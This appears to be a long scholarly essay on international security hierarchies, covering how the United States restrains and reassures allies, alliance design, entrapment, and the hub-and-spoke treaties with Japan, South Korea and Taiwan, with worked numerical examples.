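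Lake says this result shows how hard it is to separate the effects of a country's own subordination from those of its region's, and is not a sign of fragility. He has a point, because if American protection of one country also calms its neighbours, regional dummies will remove a real effect of hierarchy along with everything else the region has in common. But the same pattern would appear if hierarchy had no effect and Latin American governments spent little on defence because they had no dangerous neighbours. Lake's data are therefore good evidence that regions under American authority have smaller military budgets, but much weaker evidence that this authority is the reason.

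Even within a region, the United States does not place its troops at random. It may send them where the threat is greatest, as in South Korea. Threatened countries also spend heavily on defence, which would hide some of the savings from protection and make Lake's estimate too low. Alternatively, the United States may ally with governments that already share its aims and have few enemies, which would make the estimate too high. A country that had already decided to keep a small army would also have a good reason to seek a protector, so low spending could be a cause of subordination as well as a result. Nobody can tell from the index alone which bias is largest.

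Research on troops also suggests that their effect depends on where they are. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015) found that states spent more on defence when more American troops were deployed elsewhere in their region, but that this effect shrank as a state hosted more American troops itself. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a protector's presence reassures the whole region. Among NATO members, larger regional deployments also went with higher spending, but hosting troops strengthened the pattern. Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2018) found that citizens' willingness to fight drops significantly in countries where American troops are present. They interpret this as non-material free-riding, which is close to what Lake would predict.

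### A treaty without reassurance

Lake's index gives a country a high score for having an American alliance and no others, even if the United States does little to show that it would honour the treaty. DiGiuseppe and Shea tested whether a treaty alone is enough for an ally to spend less on defence in *Alliances, signals of support, and military effort* (2021). They expected that it would not be enough, because an ally that cuts its army and is then abandoned would be worse off than if it had never signed.

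One study covers countries other than the major powers from 1960 to 2010, with about 5,300 observations, each for one country in one year. It measures American support by combining arms transfers, troop deployments, joint exercises, nuclear deployments, leaders' visits and public statements into a single score. It then examines how the gap in military spending between American allies and other states varied with that score.

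An alliance made almost no difference to military spending where the United States sent few signals, but where the signals were stronger than in 90 per cent of cases, it was associated with spending that was lower by about 0.9 per cent of GDP. Being in a military dispute raised spending by only 0.1 per cent of GDP. The result held when DiGiuseppe and Shea left out NATO and when they accounted separately for troops. It also held for five of the six signals taken one at a time, including those that take little effort, such as speeches and visits, but not for nuclear weapons.

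It would be easy to conclude that an ally spends less as it receives more reassurance, but the coefficients do not show that. In the model that accounts for the previous year's spending, and with spending measured as a fraction of GDP, the relevant terms are

−0.003 × alliance + 0.006 × signals − 0.004 × (alliance × signals),

where "alliance" is 1 for an American ally and 0 otherwise. For a state without an alliance, one more point of signals goes with an increase of 0.006, or 0.6 per cent of GDP. For an ally, it goes with an increase of 0.006 − 0.004 = 0.002. Allies that receive strong signals therefore spend slightly more than allies that receive weak ones. They spend less only in comparison with non-allies that receive equally strong signals, a group that would include heavily armed states such as Israel.

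The likely reason, which is also a problem for Lake's data, is that Washington sends most support to states in danger, and states in danger spend more. DiGiuseppe and Shea acknowledge this and argue that it works against their hypothesis, which would make their estimate conservative. That is reasonable if threats affect allies and non-allies alike, but less so if the non-allies that Washington supports most strongly are in more hostile surroundings than its allies. The model does, however, include a measure of how hostile each state's surroundings are.

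DiGiuseppe and Shea also found that a state's rivals spent less on their armed forces when the state had both an American alliance and strong signals of support, again compared with the rivals of equally supported non-allies. They take this as a sign of deterrence, since a government that expects the United States to defend its rival has less use for an army to attack it with. They warn that if the United States withdrew support to make its allies spend more on defense, the allies' enemies might spend more too.

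South Korea's behaviour in 2018 fits the first half of that warning. In June, President Trump announced the end of joint military exercises with South Korea. Shortly afterwards, the South Korean government said it would build an aircraft carrier and raise military spending by 10 per cent, citing an uncertain security environment.

### Peace among clients

If a protector supplies order, its clients should fight one another less. Williams's result on disputes suggests they do, but it covers only one protector and does not distinguish a client's disputes with other clients from its disputes with outsiders. *Hierarchy and the Provision of Order in International Politics* (Beardsley, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems by using the trade in heavy weapons instead of treaties and troops.

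One study used records of arms transfers from 1960 to 1999 and an algorithm to sort states into communities that traded weapons mostly among themselves. It then scored how hierarchical each community was. Each state has a centrality score, which is higher the more closely arms transfers connect it to other states. A community's hierarchy score is the average gap in centrality between its most central state and each of the others. If one supplier has a centrality of 10 and its three customers have 1 each, the hierarchy score is (9 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 9. If all four states are equally central, it is 0. In 1999 the community around the United States was the most hierarchical.

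The data covered 390,914 observations, each a pair of states in one year. Neighbouring states in the same, maximally hierarchical community had a risk of conflict more than 50 per cent lower than neighbours in different communities. In communities without a dominant supplier, membership did not reliably reduce conflict. The reduction in hierarchical communities was mainly between pairs of weaker states, as one would expect if the dominant state was restraining them. It remained when Beardsley and colleagues excluded the American community. However, they divided the world into communities in six ways, and in two of these the added effect of hierarchy was too small to distinguish from zero.

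Beardsley and colleagues explain the pattern by the cost of changing suppliers. An air force that flies American jets needs American spare parts, munitions and training, and would have to replace most of these if it bought from someone else. Five countries account for about 80 per cent of the arms trade, so there are few alternatives. The supplier can use this dependence to stop its customers from fighting. Ordinary goods are easier to buy elsewhere. When the researchers repeated the analysis with commercial trade, they found more conflict within communities and no consistent effect of hierarchy.

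The arms data capture relationships that Lake's index misses, such as those between the United States and two countries with which it has no formal alliance, Egypt and Israel. They also shift the explanation away from consent, because a customer that needs spare parts may obey a supplier it resents. The peace between clients is therefore as consistent with domination as with a contract.

There was more conflict between hierarchical communities than between flatter ones. One possible reason is that strong protectors threaten each other and draw their clients into the rivalry. Van Beek, Lopate and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy and war*, propose another. They built a computer simulation in which states bargain over disputes, sometimes go to war, and can join a protector by giving it tribute, such as bases or votes at the United Nations. The protector makes war worse for outsiders who clash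 with its clients, so a state has little reason to join the same protector as its worst enemy, and hostile pairs tend to end up on different sides.

In the simulation, clients of the same protector rarely fight and clients of different protectors often do, even though being on different sides does not make any pair more hostile. Hierarchy shifts wars from pairs that share a protector to pairs that do not, without adding to the number of wars. Causation also runs in the other direction, because states look for protectors when war seems more likely. Van Beek and colleagues show how sorting could produce the pattern in the arms data, though a simulation cannot establish how much of the 50 per cent reduction is due to sorting.

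Sorting cannot be the whole explanation, as Egypt and Israel show. They fought a war in 1973, so sorting would probably have put them in opposite camps. Instead, the United States helped broker a peace treaty between them in 1979 and offered both billions of dollars a year in military aid, which they have since spent on American weapons. They have not fought a war with each other since 1973.

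## What keeps protector and client to the bargain

The United States pays its military aid to Egypt and Israel year by year, so each party can soon tell whether the others are keeping their word. A promise of defence is harder to check. The client gives up autonomy from the day it signs, while the protector may have little to do for decades before it has to go to war, and no court can force it to fight. The protector also worries that a client that feels safe may start a conflict and leave the protector to fight it.

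### Abandonment and entrapment

The client mainly fears abandonment, while the protector mainly fears entrapment. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argued that reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A state that supports its ally firmly gives the ally less reason to leave, but the ally may become more aggressive, and the state has fewer chances to ally with others. If the state limits its support, the ally behaves more carefully but may stop trusting it.

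A protector also has an enemy to think about, and each kind of commitment affects the enemy too.

| Commitment | Effect on the client | Effect on the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and explicit | Reassures it, but may embolden it | Deters it, but may provoke it |
| Weak and vague | Restrains it, but may alienate it | Leaves room for a settlement, but may look like weakness |

The protector wants to be vague with its client, to keep some bargaining power, and explicit with its enemy. It can try telling each something different in private, but Snyder points out that diplomatic messages leak and ambiguous ones are easy to misread.

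Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had this problem in July 1914. A clear promise to fight beside France and Russia might have deterred Germany, but it might also have encouraged Russia to stand firm. A clear refusal would have had the opposite effects. Grey eventually warned Germany that Britain could not stay neutral, but too late to affect German decisions. Historians still disagree about whether a clear stance either way would have prevented the war. Luigi Albertini thought it could have, but A. J. P. Taylor disagreed.

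Britain, France and Russia were all great powers before 1914, but in a hierarchical alliance the two sides need each other in different ways. The European members of NATO depended directly on the United States for help if the Soviet Union attacked. The United States needed their help less, but it depended on them indirectly because it had a strategic interest in containing Soviet power. Snyder concluded that the dilemma was milder in the Cold War than before 1914. The Europeans had no other protector of comparable strength, so Washington could disagree with them without much fear that they would leave.

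That indirect interest made the American promise more believable, but it also weakened any threat to stand aside. A protector that needs to keep its client will find it hard to convince the client that misbehaviour would end the alliance.

### Making the promise believable

A protector whose interest in a client is too small to guarantee help can station troops where an attacker would have to kill some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing the client would do the protector 6 units of harm and a war to save it would do 10. The protector would stay out, and the enemy could predict this. If the protector places a brigade on the border, leaving the brigade's destruction unanswered would add 5 units of harm in public anger and lost prestige. Staying out would then do 11 units of harm, so the protector would fight.

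The protector loses 11 by standing aside, whoever started the quarrel. The brigade therefore commits it even to wars that its client provoked, so this remedy for abandonment makes entrapment more likely. Protectors may accept that risk because, as Lake points out, foreign troops can also hold a client back. Losing troops does not always commit a government to keep fighting. The United States withdrew its marines from Beirut within months of a 1983 truck bombing there that killed 241 American servicemen.

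Treaty terms are a cheaper way to hold protector and client to the bargain. A precise treaty specifies which attacks require a response and what each ally must do, so a government that stays out cannot easily claim to have complied. A treaty can also set up joint planning or a joint command, which makes the two armies better prepared to fight together.

A client that distrusts its protector may be too weak to insist on such terms. In *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (2012), Michaela Mattes examined how a history of broken promises affects the treaties that states sign. Such a history led to stricter terms between states of similar strength, but not between a strong state and a weak one. Mattes attributes this to bargaining power. The weak state has the most to lose from a broken promise but cannot demand stricter terms, while the strong state could demand them but depends less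 on its partner's help. Japan's 1960 treaty, in which the United States promises only to "act", fits this account.

Leppo's dissertation on two-party defensive alliances since the Second World War found a more complicated pattern. As the strong state's reliability rose, treaties became more precise about when the promise applies, until the effect tapered off. Clients with the least reliable protectors therefore tended to have the vaguest treaties, the reverse of what a worried client would want. Perhaps a government that likes to keep its options open avoids both precise terms and costly rescues. Military integration varied instead with the weak state's reliability, first falling as that reliability rose and then increasing.

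A client with a weak treaty can still hope that its protector will defend it for the sake of reputation. If a protector with dozens of clients abandons one, the others have reason to reconsider what they have conceded. This gives some reassurance to a small client that is not worth defending for its own sake, but it also gives the protector a reason to fight in places that matter little to it.

### Restraining the client

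Benson and colleagues compare alliances with insurance and discuss the moral hazard that both can create. Insured motorists may drive less carefully because the insurer bears part of the cost of an accident, and a protected state may likewise bargain more aggressively with its neighbours. Most scholars of alliances regard this as harmful, but Benson and colleagues argue that it can be useful, because an enemy that expects a protected client to resist has less reason to attack. This works only if the enemy would otherwise have attacked, and if the neighbour was peaceful, the client's boldness creates a new danger.

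The simplest safeguard is to attach conditions. Most defensive treaties promise help only against an attack, so a client that starts a war has no claim under them. Conditions work less well when it is unclear who started the fighting, or when the client's defeat would hurt the protector no matter who was to blame. The United States also kept its Asian alliances separate in the 1950s partly to control each client more closely.

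A protector can also advise its client during a crisis and threaten to withhold help if the client ignores the advice. Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds analysed this with a formal model in *To Concede or to Resist?* (2014). In the model, a challenger makes a demand of a state that has an ally, and the ally may press that state to settle. The more the threatened state values the alliance, the more influence the ally has over its response. They also found statistical evidence from past disputes that alliances can restrain their members.

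Suppose a client would lose 3 by giving in to a demand and an average of 2 by resisting. On its own, it would resist. Now suppose its protector advises it to settle and would end the alliance if it refused. If the alliance's future is worth 4 to the client, it would lose 2 + 4 = 6 by resisting, so it gives in. If another protector were available and the present alliance were worth only 0.5, the client would lose 2.5 by resisting and would ignore the advice.

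The protector's influence is therefore greatest over clients with the poorest outside options, those that rank as most subordinate on Lake's index. In the example, the protector avoids a war, but the client concedes something to its enemy that it would otherwise have refused, in addition to whatever it concedes to its protector. Washington has made similar threats over clients' nuclear programmes, and a supplier of AI models could threaten to revoke access, which it could do without moving troops.

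### How often allies have drawn the United States into war

If these safeguards worked badly, we would expect the United States to have fought many wars on its clients' behalf. By 2015 it had defence pacts with more than 60 countries, home to a quarter of the world's people. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) examined American military conflicts since 1948 to see how far alliance commitments had caused them. Beckley looked for entanglement, which occurs when an alliance pulls a state into a conflict against its own interest. The term is broader than entrapment because it includes cases where the ally did not behave recklessly.

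Of the 188 militarized disputes the study covered between 1948 and 2010, only 18, a little under 10 per cent, showed some evidence of entanglement. These belonged to five larger conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these conflicts, Beckley found that other motives were important, that the United States had limited its support, or that allies had held it back.

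Beckley also found at least four cases in which alliances prevented American escalation, and seven in which the United States broke a commitment or stopped an ally from attacking someone else. American governments managed the risk by writing loopholes into treaties, avoiding burdensome promises, and having so many allies that their demands partly cancelled out. In many wars, Washington wanted to fight and had to persuade reluctant allies to join. Beckley attributes most American overreach to leaders who defined the national interest too broadly, which he calls "self-entrapment", a term he borrows from Richard Betts.

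In *Article Review 52*, a review of Beckley's study, Lind (2016) argues that self-entrapment is often entanglement. If leaders fight because they fear losing their allies' trust, their alliances have changed what they see as the national interest. Beckley counts the Korean War as a case without entanglement. Yet the National Security Council argued in 1950 that failing to resist would have gravely handicapped American efforts to maintain alliances, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson stressed South Korea's importance to Japan's security. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy administration feared that inaction would destroy its credibility over Berlin.

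The severity of the cases also matters more than their number. Vietnam was one of the worst wars the United States fought in the Cold War, and Lind would add Korea and the crises over Berlin and Cuba, which brought the country closest to nuclear war. Lind also notes that most of Beckley's cases come from the Cold War, when two superpowers faced each other. If entanglement is rarer under those conditions, the record may understate the risk since then. But the data include only disputes in which the United States took part, so they omit the wars that allies fought without it, which would support Beckley's argument.

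Beckley and Lind can both be right, because they mostly describe different dangers. Beckley has good evidence that clients seldom drag the United States into war through their own recklessness, which suggests that conditions and threats do restrain them. Lind's cases show that Washington has repeatedly run great risks because of what it believed other clients would think. Disciplining the client in question does little to prevent this, and the belief may be mistaken. American officials argued that they had to fight in Vietnam to keep the trust of NATO's members, even though those members wanted the United States to stay out.

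### Who accepts the bargain

Snyder deliberately left domestic politics out of his analysis and treated each state as a single actor. This makes the dilemma between allies easier to follow, but it hides that some people in a client state gain from the alliance and others lose. That division is the basis of Lake's *Indirect Rule*, which is about protectors that keep a friendly group in power. Lake expects such arrangements to be more common when supporting the group takes few resources and when the protector has large specific assets at risk, meaning investments that would lose much of their value if the relationship ended.

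Lake (2020), in *How to Run an Empire*, a set of conference slides, sets out a formal version. Policy in the client state lies on a line from 0, which the opposition likes best, to 1, which the protector likes best. The allied group's preferred policy is closer to the protector's than the opposition's is. Without outside help, the group can move policy to

x = λπ,

where π is its effort to influence policy and λ is its leader's competence. If the protector spends γ on supporting the group, policy moves to

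x = λ(π + γ).

Some of γ helps the group suppress its opponents, and the rest is a side payment to get the group to go further than it would like.

With invented values of λ = 0.8 and π = 0.5, the group alone moves policy to 0.4. With support of γ = 0.25, policy moves to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the protector's assets at risk are worth σ, a policy x is worth σx to the protector. When σ = 2, the shift of 0.2 is worth 0.4 and costs 0.25, so the protector should pay. When σ = 1, the shift is worth 0.2, which is less than it costs, so the protector should withhold support. The opposition is worse off in the first case because policy moves further from what it wants.

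More generally, support is worthwhile if σλ(π + γ) − γ > σλπ, or σλ > 1. The stakes have to be high or the leader competent. If the leader's competence were 0.4 instead of 0.8, σλ would be only 0.8 even with σ = 2, and support would not be worthwhile. The protector might do better to replace the leader, if it could do so easily. Lake uses these quantities to compare three regions, though he marks the values for the Middle East as tentative.

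| | Caribbean and Central America, 1898–1932 | Europe, 1945–1955 | Middle East, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the allied group's aims to Washington's | Moderate | High | Low |
| Competence of leaders | Low to moderate | High | Moderate |
| Cost of supporting the group | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost of replacing a leader | Low | High | Moderate |
| Predicted outcome | Indirect rule, with frequent changes of leader | Indirect rule, or none if aims are close enough | Indirect rule, though force or leaving politics alone is possible |

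The stability of the bargain depends most on the size of the group allied with the protector. Lake argues that a small group can govern only as an autocracy, and the rest of the population will regard the protector's authority as illegitimate. If the group is large, it can win elections, and the alliance looks voluntary. His example of a leader with a small group behind him is Adolfo Díaz, president of Nicaragua from 1911 to 1917 and again from 1926 to 1929. For a large group, it is Konrad Adenauer, chancellor of West Germany from 1949 to 1963.

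The later histories of Nicaragua and West Germany fit the theory well. Díaz asked for American marines to put down a revolt in 1912, and marines were in Nicaragua for most of the next two decades. Augusto Sandino led a guerrilla war against them from 1927, and they left in 1933. Adenauer brought West Germany into NATO in 1955 over the opposition of the Social Democrats, but by 1960 they had accepted membership, so the alliance no longer depended on who won the next election.

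*Hierarchy in the Caribbean and Central America* (2024), a chapter of Lake's book, describes how the bargain worked in Díaz's region. The elites were powerful, but they needed American help to impose their preferences on everyone else. Most public resistance took the form of anti-Americanism, since people who could not remove their own government had good reason to blame the foreign power that kept it in place. Fordham notes that the favoured faction can also draw the protector into unwanted conflicts, in the faction's own country or abroad, so indirect rule is another way a protector can become entrapped. He also thinks that indirect rule cannot be the only process at work, because resistance to American power took different forms in different places.

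### Rulers who sell autonomy

In *Political Survival and Sovereignty in International Relations*, Savage looks at the same exchange from the client's side, asking when a ruler will give up sovereignty. In Georgia, for example, Eduard Shevardnadze came to power in the early 1990s with the backing of warlords, while supporters of the president they had overthrown were in revolt. Russia offered to help defeat the rebels if Shevardnadze let Russian troops stay, brought Georgia into the Commonwealth of Independent States (a Moscow-led association of former Soviet republics), and accepted more Russian influence over his government. He agreed and stayed in power.

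While Russia helped Shevardnadze, it continued to support separatists in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia, so it was partly protecting him from forces it backed. The separatists gave Moscow influence in return for protection from the Georgian government. A protector can therefore make bargains with several groups in one country, and each bargain may make the others more necessary. Such an arrangement is hard to describe as a contract between two states, and it is some of the best evidence for the view that these alliances are a form of domination.

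Savage finds that rulers are most willing to surrender sovereignty where they profit most from holding office, for example by using political power to enrich themselves. A ruler who would lose a fortune along with the presidency has a strong reason to give a foreign state control of some decisions in order to keep the rest. The country's strength relative to its protector does not fully explain the choice, since Russia was always far stronger than Georgia, yet some Georgian leaders submitted and others resisted.

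Savage's evidence comes mainly from Russia and the other former Soviet republics, with other cases from China, Egypt and the Ottoman Empire and a statistical analysis of many countries since 1945. He does not count the Baltic states' entry into NATO as hierarchy, because the treaty gives members ostensibly equal rights and the strongest ones more responsibilities. This is defensible, but it excludes democracies that were eager for protection, where the desire to profit from office is a much less likely motive, so his argument probably explains Shevardnadze better than Adenauer.

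Bargains with narrow elites can last. European powers kept informal control over parts of Ottoman and Chinese government for decades with local support, and at one time a European-run debt agency controlled about 27 per cent of Ottoman revenue. But in Egypt, similar control provoked the Urabi uprising, and Britain invaded. Russia faced the same problem in 2014, when Ukraine's pro-Russian president fell. Moscow lost the person it had relied on and sent troops into Crimea. If a protector's influence depends on one ruler, it may have to choose between losing the client and using force when that ruler loses power.

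### Doubts about American protection since 2025

The American alliances in Europe have much broader support, and their recent difficulties began with the protector. In January 2025, President-elect Trump declined to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, a territory of Denmark, a NATO ally. Denmark had to consider whether its protector might itself be a threat, which Snyder's two fears do not cover. In June, on his way to a NATO summit in The Hague, Trump said that his commitment to the alliance's mutual defence clause depended on how one defined it.

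The summit's declaration nevertheless reaffirmed that clause, and the members agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent of GDP was to go to core military needs, compared with an earlier guideline of 2 per cent for defence as a whole. DiGiuseppe and Shea's work would predict such an increase from allies that receive weaker signals of support. But Trump had also demanded it, so the allies may have been still following their protector or preparing to do without it.

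Germany's reasons are clearer. On the night of his election victory in February 2025, Friedrich Merz, soon to be chancellor, said that Europe should gradually achieve independence from the United States. In March, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together supplied the two-thirds majority in parliament needed to amend the constitution and exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from its borrowing limits. In Lake's terms, the large group that had made the alliance so stable was now funding defence in case the alliance failed. Washington could not easily find a friendlier leader, as it once had in Nicaragua.

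## One protector and many clients: the American systems in Asia and Europe

Germany is one of more than sixty states that have defence pacts with the United States, and many of the others also have neighbours under American protection. Lake gives three reasons why a protector's clients cluster in regions. Each reason affects how much a client has to concede, so a client's terms depend partly on which other states have made the same bargain.

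### Why clients cluster

Keeping the peace for one state also makes its neighbours safer. By occupying West Germany after 1945, the United States shielded it from the Soviet Union and shielded the rest of Western Europe from a German revival. Germany's neighbours got this protection without conceding anything, and American officials worried that they would leave their defence to Washington. Lake argues that a protector in this position will try to bring the neighbours under its authority too. It can side with its existing client in local disputes until the others join to restore the balance, and in extreme cases it can threaten them with force. This is a plausible account of how a protector gains clients, but it fits poorly with the idea of a free contract, because a state that joins for this reason is escaping a disadvantage the protector created.

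Protection also becomes cheaper per client as the number of clients grows. A protector needs ships, aircraft and local bases to defend one distant state, but once it has them, it can defend a second for little more. Suppose the fleet and bases cost 20 and each client adds 2. Defending one client costs 22, while defending five costs 30, or 6 each. The United States used its bases in Panama in this way in the 1980s, when it trained and resupplied the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

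Lake concludes that clients in such a region can keep more of their sovereignty, because the protector can accept smaller concessions from each of them. But nothing compels the protector to ask for less. In Morrow's model, when protection becomes less burdensome to provide, the minimum the protector will accept falls, but the maximum the client would concede stays the same. A client with no other protector to turn to may therefore give up as much as before.

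Lake considers legitimacy perhaps the most important reason. Clients that accept a protector's right to command can help it enforce that right against a state that does not. In 1965 American troops landed in the Dominican Republic to restore order and keep the left from power. Within days the Organization of American States (OAS) had created an Inter-American Peace Force, and several weeks later a Brazilian took command of it. The Latin American contingent was always less than 14 per cent of the size of the American one. In 1964 the OAS had voted for its members to break off diplomatic relations and most trade with Cuba, which had rejected American authority.

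This support made American actions look less like conquest, but it came from other governments, not from the Dominicans or the Cubans. Lake accepts the implication that a protector can keep its authority in a country whose citizens reject it if enough similar states endorse that authority. People who see domination in these alliances could reasonably reply that a group can also dominate one of its members.

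Regions can also become more peaceful without a protector. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), founded in 1967, developed into a body for managing its members' security mainly after the United States left Vietnam. Lake calls it the main exception to his pattern.

### Separate treaties in East Asia

In Europe the United States put most of its clients into a single alliance, NATO. In East Asia it signed separate treaties with Japan in September 1951, South Korea in October 1953 and Taiwan in December 1954. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's first secretary of state, called these allies "spokes on a wheel", and scholars now call the arrangement a hub-and-spoke system.

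Each of the three had its own treaty with Washington, depended on American aid, troops or both, and had no alliance with the other two. The United States could therefore set different terms for each and cut one client's aid without consulting the others. A client that disliked its terms had no claim on the others for help, and the three had no joint council where they could press Washington together.

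The political scientist Victor Cha thinks American leaders chose separate treaties because of these advantages. In *Powerplay*, Cha (2009) uses the title's term for an asymmetric alliance designed to control the smaller ally's actions as much as possible. Chiang Kai-shek, who governed Taiwan, wanted to retake mainland China, which he had lost to the communists in 1949. Syngman Rhee, the president of South Korea, wanted to march north and reunify his country. Either might have drawn the United States into a larger war, a danger known as entrapment.

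American leaders believed in the domino theory, which held that if one small country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. They expected to have to rescue Chiang or Rhee even if they took the obvious precaution of keeping a distance from both men. In Cha's account, they therefore drew both closer and made them dependent enough to restrain. In a Carnegie Council talk on his later book, *Powerplay* (2016), Cha said that a protector gets more control this way than by "putting it to a committee vote".

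### Restraining Taiwan and South Korea

Records published by the State Department's Office of the Historian support Cha's argument well in the case of Taiwan. In 1953 Chiang's government promised to consult Washington before any major offensive against the mainland. The 1954 treaty came with stricter terms. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*, Dulles told Eisenhower that Taiwan would not use force from any of its islands without American agreement, nor would it move military equipment from the main island to the small ones off the Chinese coast.

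On paper, the restriction applied to both sides. *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Republic of China*, a telegram of November 1954, contains a draft in which the two governments observed that force used by either of them from Taiwan's territory would affect the other. Earlier that month, Taiwan's ambassador, Wellington Koo, had raised American operations from Okinawa. Walter Robertson, an assistant secretary of state, answered that it would not be appropriate to give Taiwan even a nominal formal voice in those operations. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Koo agreed and said he was only pointing out a lack of reciprocity that looked embarrassing for his government. Robertson also turned down a Taiwanese proposal for a standing council, remarking that it resembled NATO's arrangements.

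Aid gave Washington another means of control. Cha found that Eisenhower held back a shipment of aircraft until Chiang promised to stop paying guerrillas in Burma who were raiding China. The United States could keep Chiang from invading the mainland, but it could not stop him from risking a war over the offshore islands. When Chinese forces shelled the islands in 1954 and 1955, the United States asked him to withdraw from two of them, Quemoy and Matsu. He refused, and afterwards sent more troops there.

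The United States restrained South Korea more tightly. In 1954 the South Korean government agreed to leave its forces under the operational control of the United Nations Command while that command helped defend the country. The command took orders from the American government, through the Secretary of Defense, so Rhee could not send his army north without breaking the agreement. He had also promised Vice President Richard Nixon not to act unilaterally. In return, the United States offered economic and military programmes worth up to $700 million in one fiscal year.

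Even so, Rhee could put pressure on Washington. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Korea*, another Office of the Historian volume, describes a quarrel over the hwan, the South Korean currency that Seoul advanced to American forces for local spending. The Americans insisted on repaying at 254 hwan to the dollar, as existing agreements provided, rather than 180. A million hwan would bring South Korea about $3,900 at the first rate and $5,600 at the second. In October 1954 Seoul stopped the advances, and the dispute became part of the aid negotiations that ended in November.

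### Japan's part in the design

Cha's argument has to change for Japan, whose leaders had no lost territory they might start a war to recover. George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, saw Japan as the only great power in Asia and wanted to keep it on the American side. Controlling Japan meant shaping its recovery so that it became what Cha calls the "Britain of Asia". The 1951 treaty, which banned bases for other powers, served that purpose.

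On a tour of the region in early 1951, Dulles asked Australia and New Zealand about a pact of maritime states that would include Japan. Both still feared Japan and preferred that the United States supervise it closely. The Japanese didn't want to join a group either, because they thought no other member would trust them. Cha interprets the outcome as a deliberate American choice of separate alliances. But if three prospective members objected, the pact would have failed whatever the United States wanted, which makes Japan the weakest of his three cases.

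### Control inside NATO

The United States also gained a good deal of control in Europe, even though its clients there belonged to a single alliance. Lake describes NATO as a hierarchy in which the United States exercised much of its authority through the supreme commander in Europe, who has always been an American general reporting to the president. The Annual Review also required members to account for any failure to meet their defence targets.

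Alongside the common treaty, the United States had two-party agreements with individual countries, much like those in a hub-and-spoke system. Section 402 of the Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949 required countries that received American military aid to grant the United States facilities and operating rights on their territory. Lake thinks these agreements may have mattered more than the command structure, because foreign bases always give a protector some say over a client's security policy.

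Washington's authority over West Germany also gave it influence over the rest of Western Europe. It wanted a German army to share the burden of defence, preferably within NATO, but could threaten to rearm West Germany unilaterally. The other Europeans had good reason to prefer a German army inside an American-led command to one outside it. The United States pressed them to contribute more, and extended its control over the alliance, by tying its troop commitments in Europe to German rearmament.

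A shared treaty can nevertheless weaken a protector's hold on a difficult client. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three clients is worth 2 to the protector, and that defending one reckless client brings an expected loss of 3. Under separate treaties, the protector would rather lose 2 by dropping that client than lose 3 by defending it, so the client should take a threat to drop it seriously. But if all three clients share one treaty, and the other two would leave if the protector broke its promise to the first, the protector would lose 6 by dropping the reckless client. That client could then safely ignore the threat.

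France tested this in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's integrated command and told the Americans to remove their bases. France stayed in the alliance, and because it lay behind West Germany, the United States could hardly defend the other members without defending France too.

The domino theory is a problem for Cha's argument. If American leaders believed that losing Taiwan would endanger the rest of Asia, dropping Chiang would have put far more than Taiwan at risk in their eyes, just as it would have under a common treaty. Separate treaties therefore did not make the threat to abandon him, the largest one Washington had, any more believable. They probably helped more with smaller penalties, such as withholding aircraft, which Washington could impose on one client without a debate among the others.

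Lake's index of security hierarchy cannot show whether the United States had more control in its Asian or its European system. Half of the index is based on a country's alliances, and this half gives the highest score both to Japan and to any NATO member whose allies all belonged to NATO. The other half measures only American troops.

### Why Asia had no NATO

Cha's is one of several explanations for the difference between the two regions. Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein proposed another in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?* (2002). They argued that American policymakers saw Western Europeans as part of their own community and felt they could treat them as partners in a common institution, but saw Asians as different or even inferior and were reluctant to treat them as partners in this way.

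Izumikawa rejects both explanations in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System* (2020), because American leaders kept seeking a joint Asian alliance after they had signed the separate treaties. In December 1954, the month of the treaty with Taiwan, Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a policy of encouraging a "Western Pacific collective defense arrangement" with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines. The policy was meant to save money by having Asian allies supply more of the troops. Kennedy's administration had still not given up the idea in the early 1960s.

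Izumikawa's own explanation is that American protection was worth far more to each ally than anything the other two could provide. Once a client had enough of it, an alliance with its neighbours would add little security but would oblige it to help defend them. He calls this a negative connection, meaning that the stronger a client's tie to the hub, the less it wants ties to the other spokes. He used the archives to work out how each government ranked three possible arrangements.

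| Government | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint defensive alliance | Separate alliances | Joint offensive alliance |
| Japan | Separate alliances | Joint defensive alliance | Joint offensive alliance |
| South Korea | Joint offensive alliance | Separate alliances | Joint defensive alliance |
| Taiwan | Joint offensive alliance | Joint defensive alliance | Separate alliances |

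Only Japan had separate alliances as its first choice, but no joint alliance of all four governments could get everyone's consent. Japan and South Korea preferred separate alliances to a joint defensive one, and the United States and Japan preferred them to a joint offensive one.

The allies' behaviour fits these rankings. Japanese diplomats gave Dulles a draft two-party treaty on 1 February 1951, after advisers to Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida had urged him to bind the United States to Japan's defence. When an American asked whether Japan would contribute to a regional pact, the diplomats dismissed the idea at once. In 1955 Foreign Minister Mamoru Shigemitsu proposed that Japan help defend places such as Guam, but his draft also required American forces to leave Japan eventually. His officials said the promise would not cover Korea or Taiwan, and Washington decided not to pursue the proposal.

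Rhee had to force the United States into an alliance. In May 1953 Eisenhower refused him a treaty because American planners saw little strategic value in South Korea. On 18 June Rhee released 27,000 North Korean prisoners. The communists were demanding their return, so the release could have wrecked the talks to end the Korean War. American officials considered having him overthrown, but offered him a treaty instead. Izumikawa calls this coercive binding, in which a weak state with little to offer makes itself dangerous to ignore. The treaty did restrain Rhee, as Cha says, but he had wanted it more than the United States did.

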